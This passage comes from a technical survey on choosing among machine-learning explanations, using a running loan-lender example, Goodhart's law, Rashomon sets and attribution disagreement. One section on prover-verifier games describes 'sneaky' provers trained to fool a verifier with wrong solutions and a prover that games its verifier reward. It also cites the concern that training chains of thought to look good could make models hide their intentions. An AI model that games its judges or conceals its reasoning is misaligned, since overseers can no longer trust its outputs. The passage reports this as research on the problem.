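total = λ₁ × faithfulness loss + λ₂ × robustness loss + λ₃ × smoothness loss + λ₄ × complexity loss

In the basic version, the faithfulness loss is gradient mismatch, the robustness loss is the average difference between explanations of similar inputs, and the complexity loss is the L1 norm. The smoothness loss is low if related features, such as neighbouring pixels, get similar numbers within the same explanation. The user weights each loss to set how important that property is.

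According to Tadesse and colleagues, no explanation can be best on all four properties unless the model is linear. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so a single list of weights is both perfectly faithful and perfectly robust. If the gradient varies, a faithful explanation has to vary with it, which makes it less robust.

Suppose the lender stops counting savings above a cap, and two similar applicants are just below and just above it. The gradients for savings are 1.0 and 0. If the objective is gradient mismatch plus λ times the squared difference between the two explanations, the best pair of numbers is

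0.5 + d/2 and 0.5 − d/2, where d = 1/(1 + 2λ)

At λ = 0 these are the true gradients. At λ = 0.5 they are 0.75 and 0.25, and as λ grows both approach 0.5, which is wrong for both applicants.

A linear model avoids this conflict but not all the others. The lender's original model is linear, yet a faithful explanation of it has an L1 norm of 4.4, and only an empty explanation has an L1 norm of 0.

If all the inputs are known in advance, POE can find the best explanations with standard optimisation methods. Explaining inputs as they arrive is harder, because robustness depends on the explanations of other inputs that have not arrived yet. For this case, Tadesse and colleagues treat the model's gradients as noisy observations of an unknown explanation function and estimate that function with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves. This version covers faithfulness,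 robustness and smoothness but not complexity.

Older methods control robustness and faithfulness only indirectly. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradient over random points near the input. Tadesse and colleagues found that for a cubic function, a wider spread of points, δ, reduced faithfulness and left robustness unchanged, although users might expect it to make explanations more robust. The gradient of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over normally distributed points gives 3x² + 3δ². A wider spread therefore moves every explanation further from the true gradient by the same amount, so the differences between explanations stay the same. For the exponential function, averaging multiplies every gradient by the same number above 1, which makes both robustness and faithfulness worse.

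POE found better trade-offs than the other methods, but the comparison scored methods on the same losses that POE minimises. Tadesse and colleagues tested how well POE achieves chosen properties, not whether people understand the resulting explanations. They cite work by Nofshin and colleagues in which faithful explanations helped people audit a model and robust ones helped them answer "what if" questions. A user who knows the task might therefore know which property to favour, but would still have to choose how much weight to give each one.

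### A trade-off in the loan example

The lender's weights are (3.0, 1.0, 0.4). To balance faithfulness against complexity, find the explanation a that minimises

‖a − (3.0, 1.0, 0.4)‖² + λ‖a‖₁

Each feature can be solved separately. If a feature's true weight is w, reporting a positive number a costs (a − w)² + λa. The slope of this cost is 2(a − w) + λ, which is zero when

a = w − λ/2

If that gives a negative number, the best choice is 0. The penalty therefore sets any weight smaller than λ/2 to 0 and subtracts λ/2 from the rest.

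| λ | Income | Savings | Postcode | Squared distance from the true weights | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.66 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.16 | 2.0 |

Postcode drops to zero at λ = 0.8. The explanation at λ = 1 may suit the applicant, who sees two features in the right order, but it is no use to the auditor because postcode is the one feature that matters to the audit.

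Even the applicant can be misled by the weights. Income now looks five times as important as savings, although its true weight is only three times as large. An applicant who needs another 0.6 points would conclude that savings must rise by 1.2, when 0.6 would be enough. A penalty on the number of features avoids this distortion. If the penalty is 0.5 per feature, the best explanation is (3.0, 1.0, 0), because leaving out postcode adds only 0.4² = 0.16 to the squared distance, which is less than the 0.5 penalty it avoids. A lender could also use the L1 penalty to choose the features and then report their original weights.

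The auditor can recover some information if the lender discloses λ. At λ = 1, a zero means that the true weight lies between −0.5 and 0.5. To see every weight above 0.1, the auditor would have to insist on a λ of no more than 0.2. As with proximity scores, the result also depends on the units. If postcode were measured in units ten times as large, its weight would be 4.0 and would be the last to reach zero.

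The same penalty has a different effect when it is applied while training a model. Suppose the lender trains a new linear model to reproduce its old scores, with an L1 penalty of λ = 1 on the weights. If the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale, the arithmetic is the same and the new weights are (2.5, 0.5, 0). The zero is now accurate, because the new model ignores postcode. But if postcode is correlated with income, the weight on income may include part of postcode's old effect, and the auditor would have to check for that separately.

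### Choosing the best of N explanations

In the loan example, anyone can compare an explanation with the true weights. Usually, though, a researcher sees each explanation's score but not how well it would serve people, and picks the one that scores best.

Goodhart's law is a warning about this practice. Its common wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, trace it to the economist Charles Goodhart. In the 1970s, central banks looked for quantities with a stable relationship to inflation and adopted them as targets, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. Thomas and Uminsky also describe a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant of the ways this can happen, which applies to explanations as follows:

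| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A top score is partly luck | The best-scoring of 20 explanations is less useful than its score suggests |
| Extremal | The relationship changes at extreme values | Cutting ten features to four helps the reader, but cutting four to none leaves nothing to read |
| Causal | The proxy accompanies the goal without causing it | Simple models have short explanations, but shortening an explanation doesn't simplify the model |
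| Adversarial | Someone games the proxy | A lender moves postcode to third place because reviewers check only the top two features |

The regressional effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a researcher generates N candidate explanations and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let P be the proxy score and Q the true quality, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. If P and Q are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

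Q = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where Z is a standard normal variable that is independent of P. The researcher chooses by P alone, so the expected value of Z for the chosen explanation is still 0. This leaves

expected Q of the chosen explanation = ρ × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal values. For N = 20, m(N) is 1.87. If ρ is 0.3, the expected gain in true quality is 0.3 × 1.87 = 0.56 standard deviations. This correlation is realistic, since the best of Liedeker and colleagues' counterfactual scores had a correlation of 0.31 with people's ratings over all their data.

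A gain of 0.56 is useful, because an explanation at that level is better than about 71% of the candidates. But the gain measured by the proxy score is 1.87, more than three times as much, and the chosen explanation will still be worse than average about 28% of the time. Increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 1,000 raises the expected gain only to 0.97, whereas doubling the correlation to 0.6 raises it to 1.12 with the original 20.

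Among the top 5% of candidates by proxy score, the narrower range of scores reduces a correlation of 0.3 between score and true quality to about 0.12, but these candidates' average quality is still 0.62 standard deviations above the mean. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls cases like this "benign", because the correlation among the top candidates approaches zero but true quality keeps rising as selection becomes stricter. A weak correlation among highly optimised explanations is therefore not enough to show that optimisation did harm.

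### When stricter selection lowers quality

If a proxy and true quality are jointly normal and positively correlated, selecting more strictly on the proxy always raises expected quality. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) define the proxy as the true quality plus an error. They show that the rule may no longer hold if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

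In one of their cases, quality lies between 0 and 1 and the error is independent of it but follows a power law, so huge errors are rare but not negligible. As selection becomes stricter, quality first rises and then falls back to the average of all the candidates. It falls because a very high proxy score is weak evidence of quality. To reach a score of 10, a perfect explanation needs an error of at least 9, and a worthless one needs an error of at least 10. With one of the power laws they plot, the worthless explanation is 77% as likely as the perfect one to reach that score. With a normal error that has a standard deviation of 1, it would be almost 15,000 times less likely, and the score would be strong evidence of quality.

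The decline can begin early. For small power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the score and the true goal. This threshold is about 14% when the correlation is 0.99, and it falls to 1% only when the correlation reaches 0.99995.

If the error is independent of quality, selecting by the proxy does at least as well on average as choosing at random, because a better explanation is at least as likely to reach any given score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error depends on quality because the worst candidates have more of the very large errors. Expected quality then falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality.

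Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example, in which quality averages 1 and is never negative, and low quality tends to come with large errors. In one version, candidates with proxy scores above 20 have an expected quality of only about 1/20² = 0.0025.

Few scores for explanations fit these theorems literally. Most have a best possible value, such as 0 for gradient mismatch, so scores cannot keep improving indefinitely. A more realistic danger is that a small group of bad explanations scores at or near that value. For example, an empty explanation is perfectly sparse, and one that never changes is perfectly robust.

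Suppose 1% of candidates are flawed in this way. They outscore all the others, but their true quality is 2 standard deviations below average. The other 99% follow the normal model with ρ = 0.3.

| Number of candidates | Chance that at least one is flawed | Expected quality if none could be flawed | Expected quality with the 1% flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.56 | 0.09 |
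| 100 | 63% | 0.75 | −0.99 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.97 | −2.00 |

Choosing the highest-scoring explanation helps when there are five candidates but does serious harm when there are a hundred. This is hard to detect from the overall correlation, which is still about 0.20 if the flawed explanations score 4 standard deviations above average. A study that validates the score on 30 random candidates has a 74% chance of including no flawed ones, but an optimiser searching millions of explanations would almost certainly find one.

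### A leaderboard score that lost its value

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of Goodhart's law on a public leaderboard. Its systems answer questions from Wikipedia articles and explain each answer by selecting the sentences that support it. The leaderboard ranks them by joint F1, a score that compares both the answer and the selected sentences with human annotations.

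Schuff and colleagues collected human ratings for ten of these systems and for five artificial ones built from correct or random answers and sentences. Each of the 75 participants rated 25 answers from one system, for example on whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct. The researchers then calculated the correlation between joint F1 and the ratings for systems submitted within a 12-month window, which they moved forward in time. The correlations fell from moderately positive to weak, and some became negative.

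Goodhart's law predicts this, but the evidence is weak. The ten systems are spread over several years, so each window contains few of them, and each system had only five raters. If a window contained four systems, there would be only six pairs to compare, and reversing one pair would change the correlation by about 0.33. Later systems may also have had more similar scores, which alone would weaken the correlation. Schuff and colleagues describe their evidence as initial.

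They suggest that using several scores might have slowed the decline. Thomas and Uminsky also recommend several measures, because it is harder to game them all at once. How much this helps depends on whether the scores make the same mistakes. If k equally good scores each have a correlation of ρ with true quality and a correlation of r with one another, their average has a correlation of

ρ√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

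Suppose four scores each have a correlation of ρ = 0.3 with quality. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation between any two scores is only r = 0.09, and their average has a correlation of 0.53 with quality. Using the average instead of a single score then raises the expected gain from choosing the best of 20 from 0.56 to 0.99. If the scores are nearly identical, with r = 0.9, the average has a correlation of only 0.31 with quality, and the expected gain is 0.58.

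Combining opposing scores also guards against some extreme explanations. An empty explanation of the lender's model has the best possible L1 norm, zero, but its squared distance from the true weights is 3.0² + 1.0² + 0.4² = 10.16. Minimising an objective that includes both scores will not select the empty explanation unless the complexity penalty is very large (λ of 6 or more).

### Training language models to write checkable solutions

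A learned judge can replace a formula. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used one at OpenAI to train language models to write solutions that are easy for someone to check, a property they call legibility (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*).

A model trained on grade-school maths problems and rewarded only for correct final answers became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate as training went on.

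Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models against each other. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, usually a much smaller model, judges them. Each round has three steps:

1. Train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. Train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
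3. Add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round.

Sneaky solutions expose weaknesses in the verifier that the next round of training can correct. Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and the contractors judged them faster and more reliably. By the end, the helpful solutions were as legible as the starting model's and more often correct. The contractors also became worse at spotting errors in sneaky solutions, although this result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

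Training for legibility reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) summarises these results as about 60% accuracy after the game and 80% after training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Training was unstable and the solutions were poor when the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, while a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read.

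Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was correct. In early rounds, this eventually drove the prover's accuracy on its training problems below 20%, a direct example of Goodhart's law. Retraining the verifier on the resulting solutions generally made it harder to fool in later rounds, and some verifiers eventually resisted being fooled for a full training run of 8,000 steps. But in another pilot study with the same possible flaws, people became no better at judging the solutions, which is limited evidence that the more robust proxy did not make the text more legible.

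Legibility is also different from faithfulness. Kirchner and colleagues point out that a legible solution lets a reader check the answer without showing how the model reached it. They warn that training a model's chain of thought to look good could make the model less accurate and encourage it to hide its intentions. As of September 2026, OpenAI says it hides the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning.

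Kirchner and colleagues proposed leaving the chain of thought alone and training a second model to turn it into a readable proof. Kim and Lee tested this by training a solver for correctness, freezing it, and then training a translator to rewrite its solutions so a small verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and it lost reward if it made a wrong answer look especially convincing.

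| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator removed almost all of the loss of accuracy and kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. However, the accuracy gap between this method and the ordinary game may be exaggerated. Kim and Lee note that the ordinary prover wrote its proof without reasoning first, which could account for much of its low accuracy. They did not test legibility with people, and report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

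Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. This is a much weaker requirement than faithfulness to the solver's reasoning. If the solver guesses correctly, the translator can write a clean derivation of the same answer and get full reward. A reader could check that the answer is right and still wrongly believe that the solver had worked it out.

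## How sets of rival explanations are produced

Optimising a score usually leaves one explanation, which gives a person nothing to choose between. To offer a choice, a researcher has to produce several candidates that differ in ways the reader cares about. Rival explanations come from three sources:

| Source | Example from the lender | What the choice affects |
|---|---|---|
| Several models fit the data equally well | One model relies mostly on income and another on savings | Who gets a loan |
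| Several methods explain the same model differently | One method ranks income first and another ranks savings first | What the reader believes about the model |
| Several partial accounts of one prediction are true | "Raise your income by 0.2" and "raise your savings by 0.6" | Which part of the truth the reader sees |

A lender can choose among models only before it starts using one. Once it has used a model to refuse an applicant, a clear explanation of another model doesn't explain the refusal, even if the two models are equally accurate. If two methods give conflicting explanations of the same model, one may be wrong, and readers can't tell which by picking the one they prefer. Readers' preferences are a safer guide for choosing among partial accounts, since all of those are true.

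### Models that fit the data equally well

The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

Rashomon set = all models f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ

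Here F is a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L is a model's average loss on the training data (for example, its error rate), f̂ is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is the margin within which models count as performing "equally well".

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of model that predict loan defaults from data supplied by FICO, a credit scoring company. The table shows four of them. A reliance of 1.18 on a feature means the model's loss rises by 18% when the researchers scramble that feature, and 1.00 means it doesn't rise at all.

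| Model | Test accuracy | Reliance on an outside risk score | Reliance on recent credit inquiries | Reliance on share of credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.723 | **1.18** | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 0.727 | **1.15** | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 1.02 | 1.02 | **1.23** |
| Two-layer additive model | 0.738 | 1.01 | **1.08** | 1.00 |

If we use test error as L, the best model has an error of 0.262. A margin of θ = 0.02 includes six of the seven models, but a margin of 0.01 includes only two. The accuracies are uncertain by about 0.02, so the narrower margin may exclude models by chance.

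Models trained with the same algorithm can perform similarly but produce different explanations. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained 100 tree-based models to identify which object in a traffic scene caused a car's action. Random choices during training made the models differ. They performed within 2% of one another, but their explanations disagreed considerably.

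Some of this variety may disappear with more data. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) compared Shapley-value explanations of high-performing models on five datasets. The explanations varied widely when the models were trained on fewer than 128 examples and became more alike as the sample grew. But the comparison covered only a few of the best models that standard algorithms found for each dataset, so explanations of other models could still differ.

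### Why noisy data enlarges the set

Noise here means randomness in the outcomes. Two borrowers with identical records may end up differently because one of them loses a job. Suppose a model has an error rate of e, and noise then flips each outcome with probability ρ. The model's new error rate is

e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

If the noise rate ρ is 20%, one model's error rate rises from 10% to 26%, and another's rises from 14% to 28.4%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4 because the better model has more correct predictions that noise can turn into errors. A margin of 3 points now includes both models.

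Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a longer route that depends on what analysts do:

1. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from one example to the next.
2. This variation makes models do worse on new data than on their training data.
3. The analyst notices the problem by testing on held-out data and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
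4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class.

That share is called the Rashomon ratio. Semenova, Chen and colleagues observed the fourth step in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. But a larger ratio doesn't necessarily mean more models to choose from, because the total number of models also matters. A ratio of one in ten gives a hundred models if there are a thousand in total, while one in a thousand gives a million if there are a billion.

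They also found that noise tends to increase how often models in the set disagree about individual cases, even if the analyst keeps the original model class. This gives the lender more choice, but it also makes more applicants' outcomes depend on which model the lender happens to pick.

### When a large set contains a simple model

Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove that a Rashomon set of complex models contains simple ones if three conditions hold:

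- Every model in the set has a simple model within a distance δ of it.
- The loss changes gradually as the model changes (a condition called Lipschitz continuity), so a simple model very close to a good one cannot be much worse.
- The set is wide enough to hold balls of radius δ.

Each ball then contains a simple model, so the set has at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls that fit inside it. For example, if the models are points on a line, the Rashomon set is 10 units long and δ = 1, then five balls fit, each 2 units across. The set must therefore contain at least five simple models. If the set is only 1.5 units long, no ball fits and there is no guarantee, even if the set contains a billion nearly identical models. The guarantee depends on how varied the models are, not how many there are.

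Researchers can rarely check all these conditions, so Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest a practical test. If several very different algorithms perform about equally well, the set is probably large, and a search for a simple model is worthwhile. The FICO data fits this pattern. Rudin and colleagues report a decision tree with seven leaves (end points) that is about 72% accurate, close to the accuracy of more complex models. The organisers of the competition that used the data had believed that no accurate interpretable model existed.

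The argument is much weaker for explaining a model already in use. Rudin and colleagues point out that an explanation of a fixed model has to match that model's outputs, which contain no noise. Simplifying the explanation will therefore usually make it less faithful.

### Listing every good decision tree

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced TreeFARMS, the first method to list a complete Rashomon set of decision trees. It scores each tree by

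objective = share of examples misclassified + λ × number of leaves

and keeps every tree within a chosen percentage of the best objective. It works in three steps:

1. Find the best tree with an existing optimiser and calculate the threshold.
2. Grow partial trees, and discard any that would exceed the threshold even if the unfinished parts made no mistakes.
3. Combine the remaining branches into complete trees. Storing branches with the same objective together saves memory.

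Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best tree has five leaves and misclassifies 28% of examples. Its objective is 0.28 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.33, and a 5% margin puts the threshold at 0.3465. If a partial tree already has five leaves and its finished leaves misclassify 30% of all examples, any tree grown from it has an objective of at least 0.35, so TreeFARMS discards the partial tree and everything that could grow from it. A complete tree with three leaves and 31% errors has an objective of 0.34 and stays in the set.

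This pruning is necessary because there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees with 10 yes-or-no features and a depth of at most 4. Even the good trees can be too numerous to read. For COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, Xin and colleagues found about 10¹² trees within 15% of the best objective when λ was 0.005. Looking at them all would take more than 31,000 years at one tree per second. Rudin and colleagues show a set of only 1,365 trees for the same data, so the number depends heavily on the settings.

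TreeFARMS needs the margin in advance and doesn't produce the trees in order, so a researcher who stops it early may miss the best ones. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with SORTD, which lists the best trees first. For each possible split, SORTD keeps sorted lists of left and right branches. Suppose the best two left branches score 0.10 and 0.40, where lower is better, and the best two right branches score 0.10 and 0.32. The best combination scores 0.20. The next-best combination replaces one of those branches with the next on its list, which gives 0.42 or 0.50, so SORTD produces the tree that scores 0.42 and saves the other for later.

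In tests by Arslan and colleagues, SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS, but both methods require yes-or-no features and become impractical for deep trees. The researchers also compared the most important features in the best 100 trees with those in the best 10,000, and the top five largely matched in 26 of 29 datasets. A hundred trees may therefore be enough to summarise which features matter, but someone who wants an unusual tree may have to look much further down the ranking.

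### Disagreement among attribution methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists mostly compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. Almost all thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared.

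Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures and applied six attribution methods to four datasets. Rank correlation compares how two methods order all the features, and rank agreement is the share of the top features that both methods put in the same position.

| Data | Methods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | All 15 pairs of methods | 10 pairs had negative rank correlations on some predictions |
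| News articles | All 15 pairs of methods | Rank agreement on the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1 |
| Images, divided into regions | LIME and KernelSHAP | Rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Images, pixel by pixel | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation of 0.001 |

Agreement on COMPAS looked better when measured only by the fraction of top-five features that two methods shared. But COMPAS has just seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three, and this measure cannot fall below 0.6.

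On COMPAS, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The loan example suggests why. Suppose an applicant has the value 1 for income, 4 for savings and 0 for postcode. The gradient is (3.0, 1.0, 0.4), which ranks income first, while gradient × input gives (3.0, 4.0, 0), which ranks savings first. Both are correct, so, as with gradient matching, the reader has to decide whether to ask how the score would respond to small changes or how the applicant reached that score.

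Some disagreements may come from errors in the explanations, rather than from methods answering different questions. Krishna and colleagues found that methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a logistic regression. They suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so the methods make different mistakes. If so, the set contains wrong explanations as well as alternative ones.

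*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that explanation methods agree about it, rather than offering a choice of explanations. This training changes the model, so the later agreement doesn't show which method was right about the original model.

### Counterfactuals that differ from one another

A search for the smallest change that gets a loan approved may return several near copies, such as raising income by 0.20 or by 0.21. To get real alternatives, a researcher can search for several counterfactuals at once and reward them for being far apart. For two counterfactuals, the quantity to minimise could be

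cost = total size of the two changes − μ × distance between them

where every counterfactual must lead to approval and μ sets the weight of the reward. With more than two, the researcher can use the average distance over all pairs.

The four changes from earlier would each get the loan applicant approved: income +0.2, savings +0.6, postcode +1.5, and income +0.1 combined with savings +0.3. The table shows the main pairs, with the lowest score in each column in bold. Sizes and distances are sums of the differences in each feature.

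| Pair | Total size | Distance | Cost at μ = 0 | Cost at μ = 0.75 | Cost at μ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, mixture | 0.6 | 0.4 | **0.60** | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Income, savings | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | **0.20** | −0.20 |
| Income, postcode | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.70 | 0.43 | −0.43 |
| Savings, postcode | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.10 | 0.53 | **−0.53** |

With no reward for diversity, the applicant sees two options that both involve earning more. A moderate reward replaces one of them with a change in savings alone, which helps someone who can save but cannot get a raise. If the reward is too large, the search drops the option with the smallest change and returns one that involves moving house. Diversity is itself a proxy, and rewarding it too heavily produces options that differ from each other but are not useful.

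The distance also has to measure differences that matter to the applicant. This formula would not distinguish raising income by working longer hours from raising it by changing jobs. A simpler approach is to find the smallest change in each feature separately, so that savings appears whatever the value of μ. But this misses explanations that combine changes to several features, and a model with hundreds of features would give far too many options.

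### Keeping every trade-off

Combining several scores into one weighted objective requires someone to choose the weights before seeing the explanations. Computing a Pareto front postpones that choice by keeping every explanation that no other dominates. One explanation dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one.

Here are all eight subsets of the lender's true weights that could be reported. The error is the squared distance between the reported subset and the full list of weights, and lower is better on both scores.

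| Features reported | Number of features | Error | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10.16 | Yes |
| Income | 1 | 1.16 | Yes |
| Savings | 1 | 9.16 | No |
| Postcode | 1 | 10.00 | No |
| Income, savings | 2 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Income, postcode | 2 | 1.00 | No |
| Savings, postcode | 2 | 9.00 | No |
| All three | 3 | 0 | Yes |

The front removes half of the candidates, but the auditor loses every short explanation that mentions postcode. "Postcode: 0.4" is removed because "income: 3.0" is just as short and has a lower error. If the researcher adds the error on the postcode weight as a third score, "postcode" and "income, postcode" both join the front. Adding scores therefore keeps explanations that more readers need, but it also leaves more to read, in this case six of the eight candidates.

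Trying many weights in a single objective doesn't always recover the whole front. Suppose three explanations have an error and a size of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). None dominates another, so all three are on the front. With equal weights their totals are 10, 12 and 10. Shifting weight from one measure to the other leaves the middle total at 12 and lowers one of the other two, so the middle explanation is never chosen, although it may be the compromise most readers want.

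If a researcher has already listed the candidates, finding the front only requires comparing their scores. Arslan and colleagues did this for models. They took the 10 million best trees on accuracy and size, and measured how much each tree's true positive rate differed between two groups of people. The front showed how much accuracy a user would have to give up for a given improvement in fairness.

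### What the generator leaves out

The generator is the method that produces candidate explanations, and people can choose only from the candidates it produces. Xin and colleagues measured how much ordinary methods leave out. On the Monk2 benchmark dataset, TreeFARMS found 10⁸ good trees in about 46 seconds. In the same time, BART, which samples plausible trees, found 488 distinct trees. Other common methods found about 20,000, but most of the trees from these methods were not good enough to be in the Rashomon set.

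Suppose that one good tree in 10,000 does not use postcode. Even if BART's 488 trees were a random sample of the good ones, they would have only about a 5% chance of including such a tree. For a 99% chance, the lender would need about 46,000 trees.

A complete list still depends on choices made before the search. If the lender codes income only as "above £40,000" or "not above £40,000", no tree can treat someone on £30,000 differently from someone on £10,000. The accuracy margin also excludes candidates. Suppose 80% of applicants would repay, and the auditor accepts any tree whose error rate, averaged over repayers and defaulters, is at most 20%. A tree that refuses every defaulter and 40% of repayers passes this test. But its overall error is 32%, so a lender who lists only trees with an overall error below 25% will leave it out. Xin and colleagues prove how far the margin must widen to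 include every tree that does well on an average of this kind.

The main ways of securing variety leave out different things:

| Approach | What it secures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with other algorithms or random choices | Some different models at low cost | Most of the Rashomon set |
| Random sampling from the Rashomon set | A representative selection | Rare models |
| Complete enumeration | Every model within the class and margin | Models outside them |
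| Rewarding distance | Candidates that are far apart | Differences the distance doesn't measure |
| Pareto front | Every best trade-off among the chosen scores | Candidates whose advantage has no score |

A few well-separated counterfactuals are probably enough for the applicant, who needs only one workable option. The auditor may need to know whether the lender could have done without postcode. One accurate tree that doesn't use postcode would show that it could, and a sample might contain one. But if the lender claims that no such tree exists, only a complete enumeration can support the claim, and only for the class of trees and the margin that the lender used.

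## How people choose among explanations

People routinely choose among explanations because almost every event has more causes than anyone would want to list. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research in philosophy and psychology on how they choose. He argued that AI researchers mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, even though they understand the models too well to judge what would help a layperson.

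### Selection by contrast

Miller gives the example of a few-paragraph story about a fatal car accident. The story contains over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant, but people usually pick only one or two causes as the explanation.

People choose explanations mainly by contrast. Someone who asks "Why did P happen?" usually means "Why P rather than Q?", where Q, which Miller calls the foil, is what they expected. A good answer names a cause that differs between the two cases. In Miller's example, flies and beetles both have six legs, but the fly has five eyes and the beetle has two. The number of eyes therefore explains why an image shows a fly rather than a beetle, while the number of legs doesn't. *Explainable AI* (2017), crediting the philosopher Peter Lipton, notes that a contrastive question is often easier to answer because the explainer only has to know how the two cases differ,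 not every cause of the event.

In the loan example, the lender approves scores of 5.0 and the applicant has 4.4. The right answer to "Why was I refused?" depends on which approved person the applicant has in mind:

| Approved person | Income | Savings | Postcode | Score | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's colleague | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 | Income |
| The applicant's neighbour | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 5.0 | Savings |
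| A cousin in another area | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | Postcode |

All three answers are true, but choosing by proximity would favour income even if the applicant had asked about the cousin.

People also prefer causes that are abnormal, deliberate or necessary for the outcome. They explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger by its faulty seals rather than by the oxygen in the atmosphere. The explosion needed both, but oxygen is present at every launch. This preference could lead the auditor to overlook postcode, because the lender uses it for every applicant and so it seems as normal as the oxygen. Postcode stands out only if the auditor compares this lender with one that ignores it.

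The explanation people choose can also affect what they infer next. Miller describes an experiment by Tania Lombrozo with an invented flower that bends over as it grows. A chemical in the stem causes the bending, which helps spread pollen. People who explained the bending by the chemical were more likely to expect another flower with that chemical to bend. An applicant who settles on "income" as the reason might similarly overestimate how much income matters in other people's applications.

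Most of this evidence comes from short stories about everyday events. It is a good guide to which explanations people will find natural, but it doesn't show that those explanations help people predict what a model will do.

### Letting response times choose a model

People can also influence the choice without stating a preference. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, searched for the model whose outputs people could predict fastest. They looked for the model M that maximises

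p(X | M) × p(M)

where X is the data. The first factor is high for any model above a chosen accuracy threshold, so the choice among accurate models depends on p(M), which represents how easy the model is to use. Researchers normally fill in p(M) with a formula such as sparsity. Lage and colleagues estimated it from people, using a human-interpretability score (HIS) for each input x:

HIS(x, M) = max-RT − mean-RT(x, M)

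Mean-RT is the average time people take to predict the model's output, and max-RT is a cap that excludes outliers. The score is max-RT minus mean-RT, or 0 if the average exceeds the cap. With a cap of 60 seconds, a tree that takes people 20 seconds scores 40 and one that takes 32 seconds scores 28. A model's p(M) is proportional to its average score over a sample of inputs.

Timing people on hundreds of models would cost too much, so the method tests only a few:

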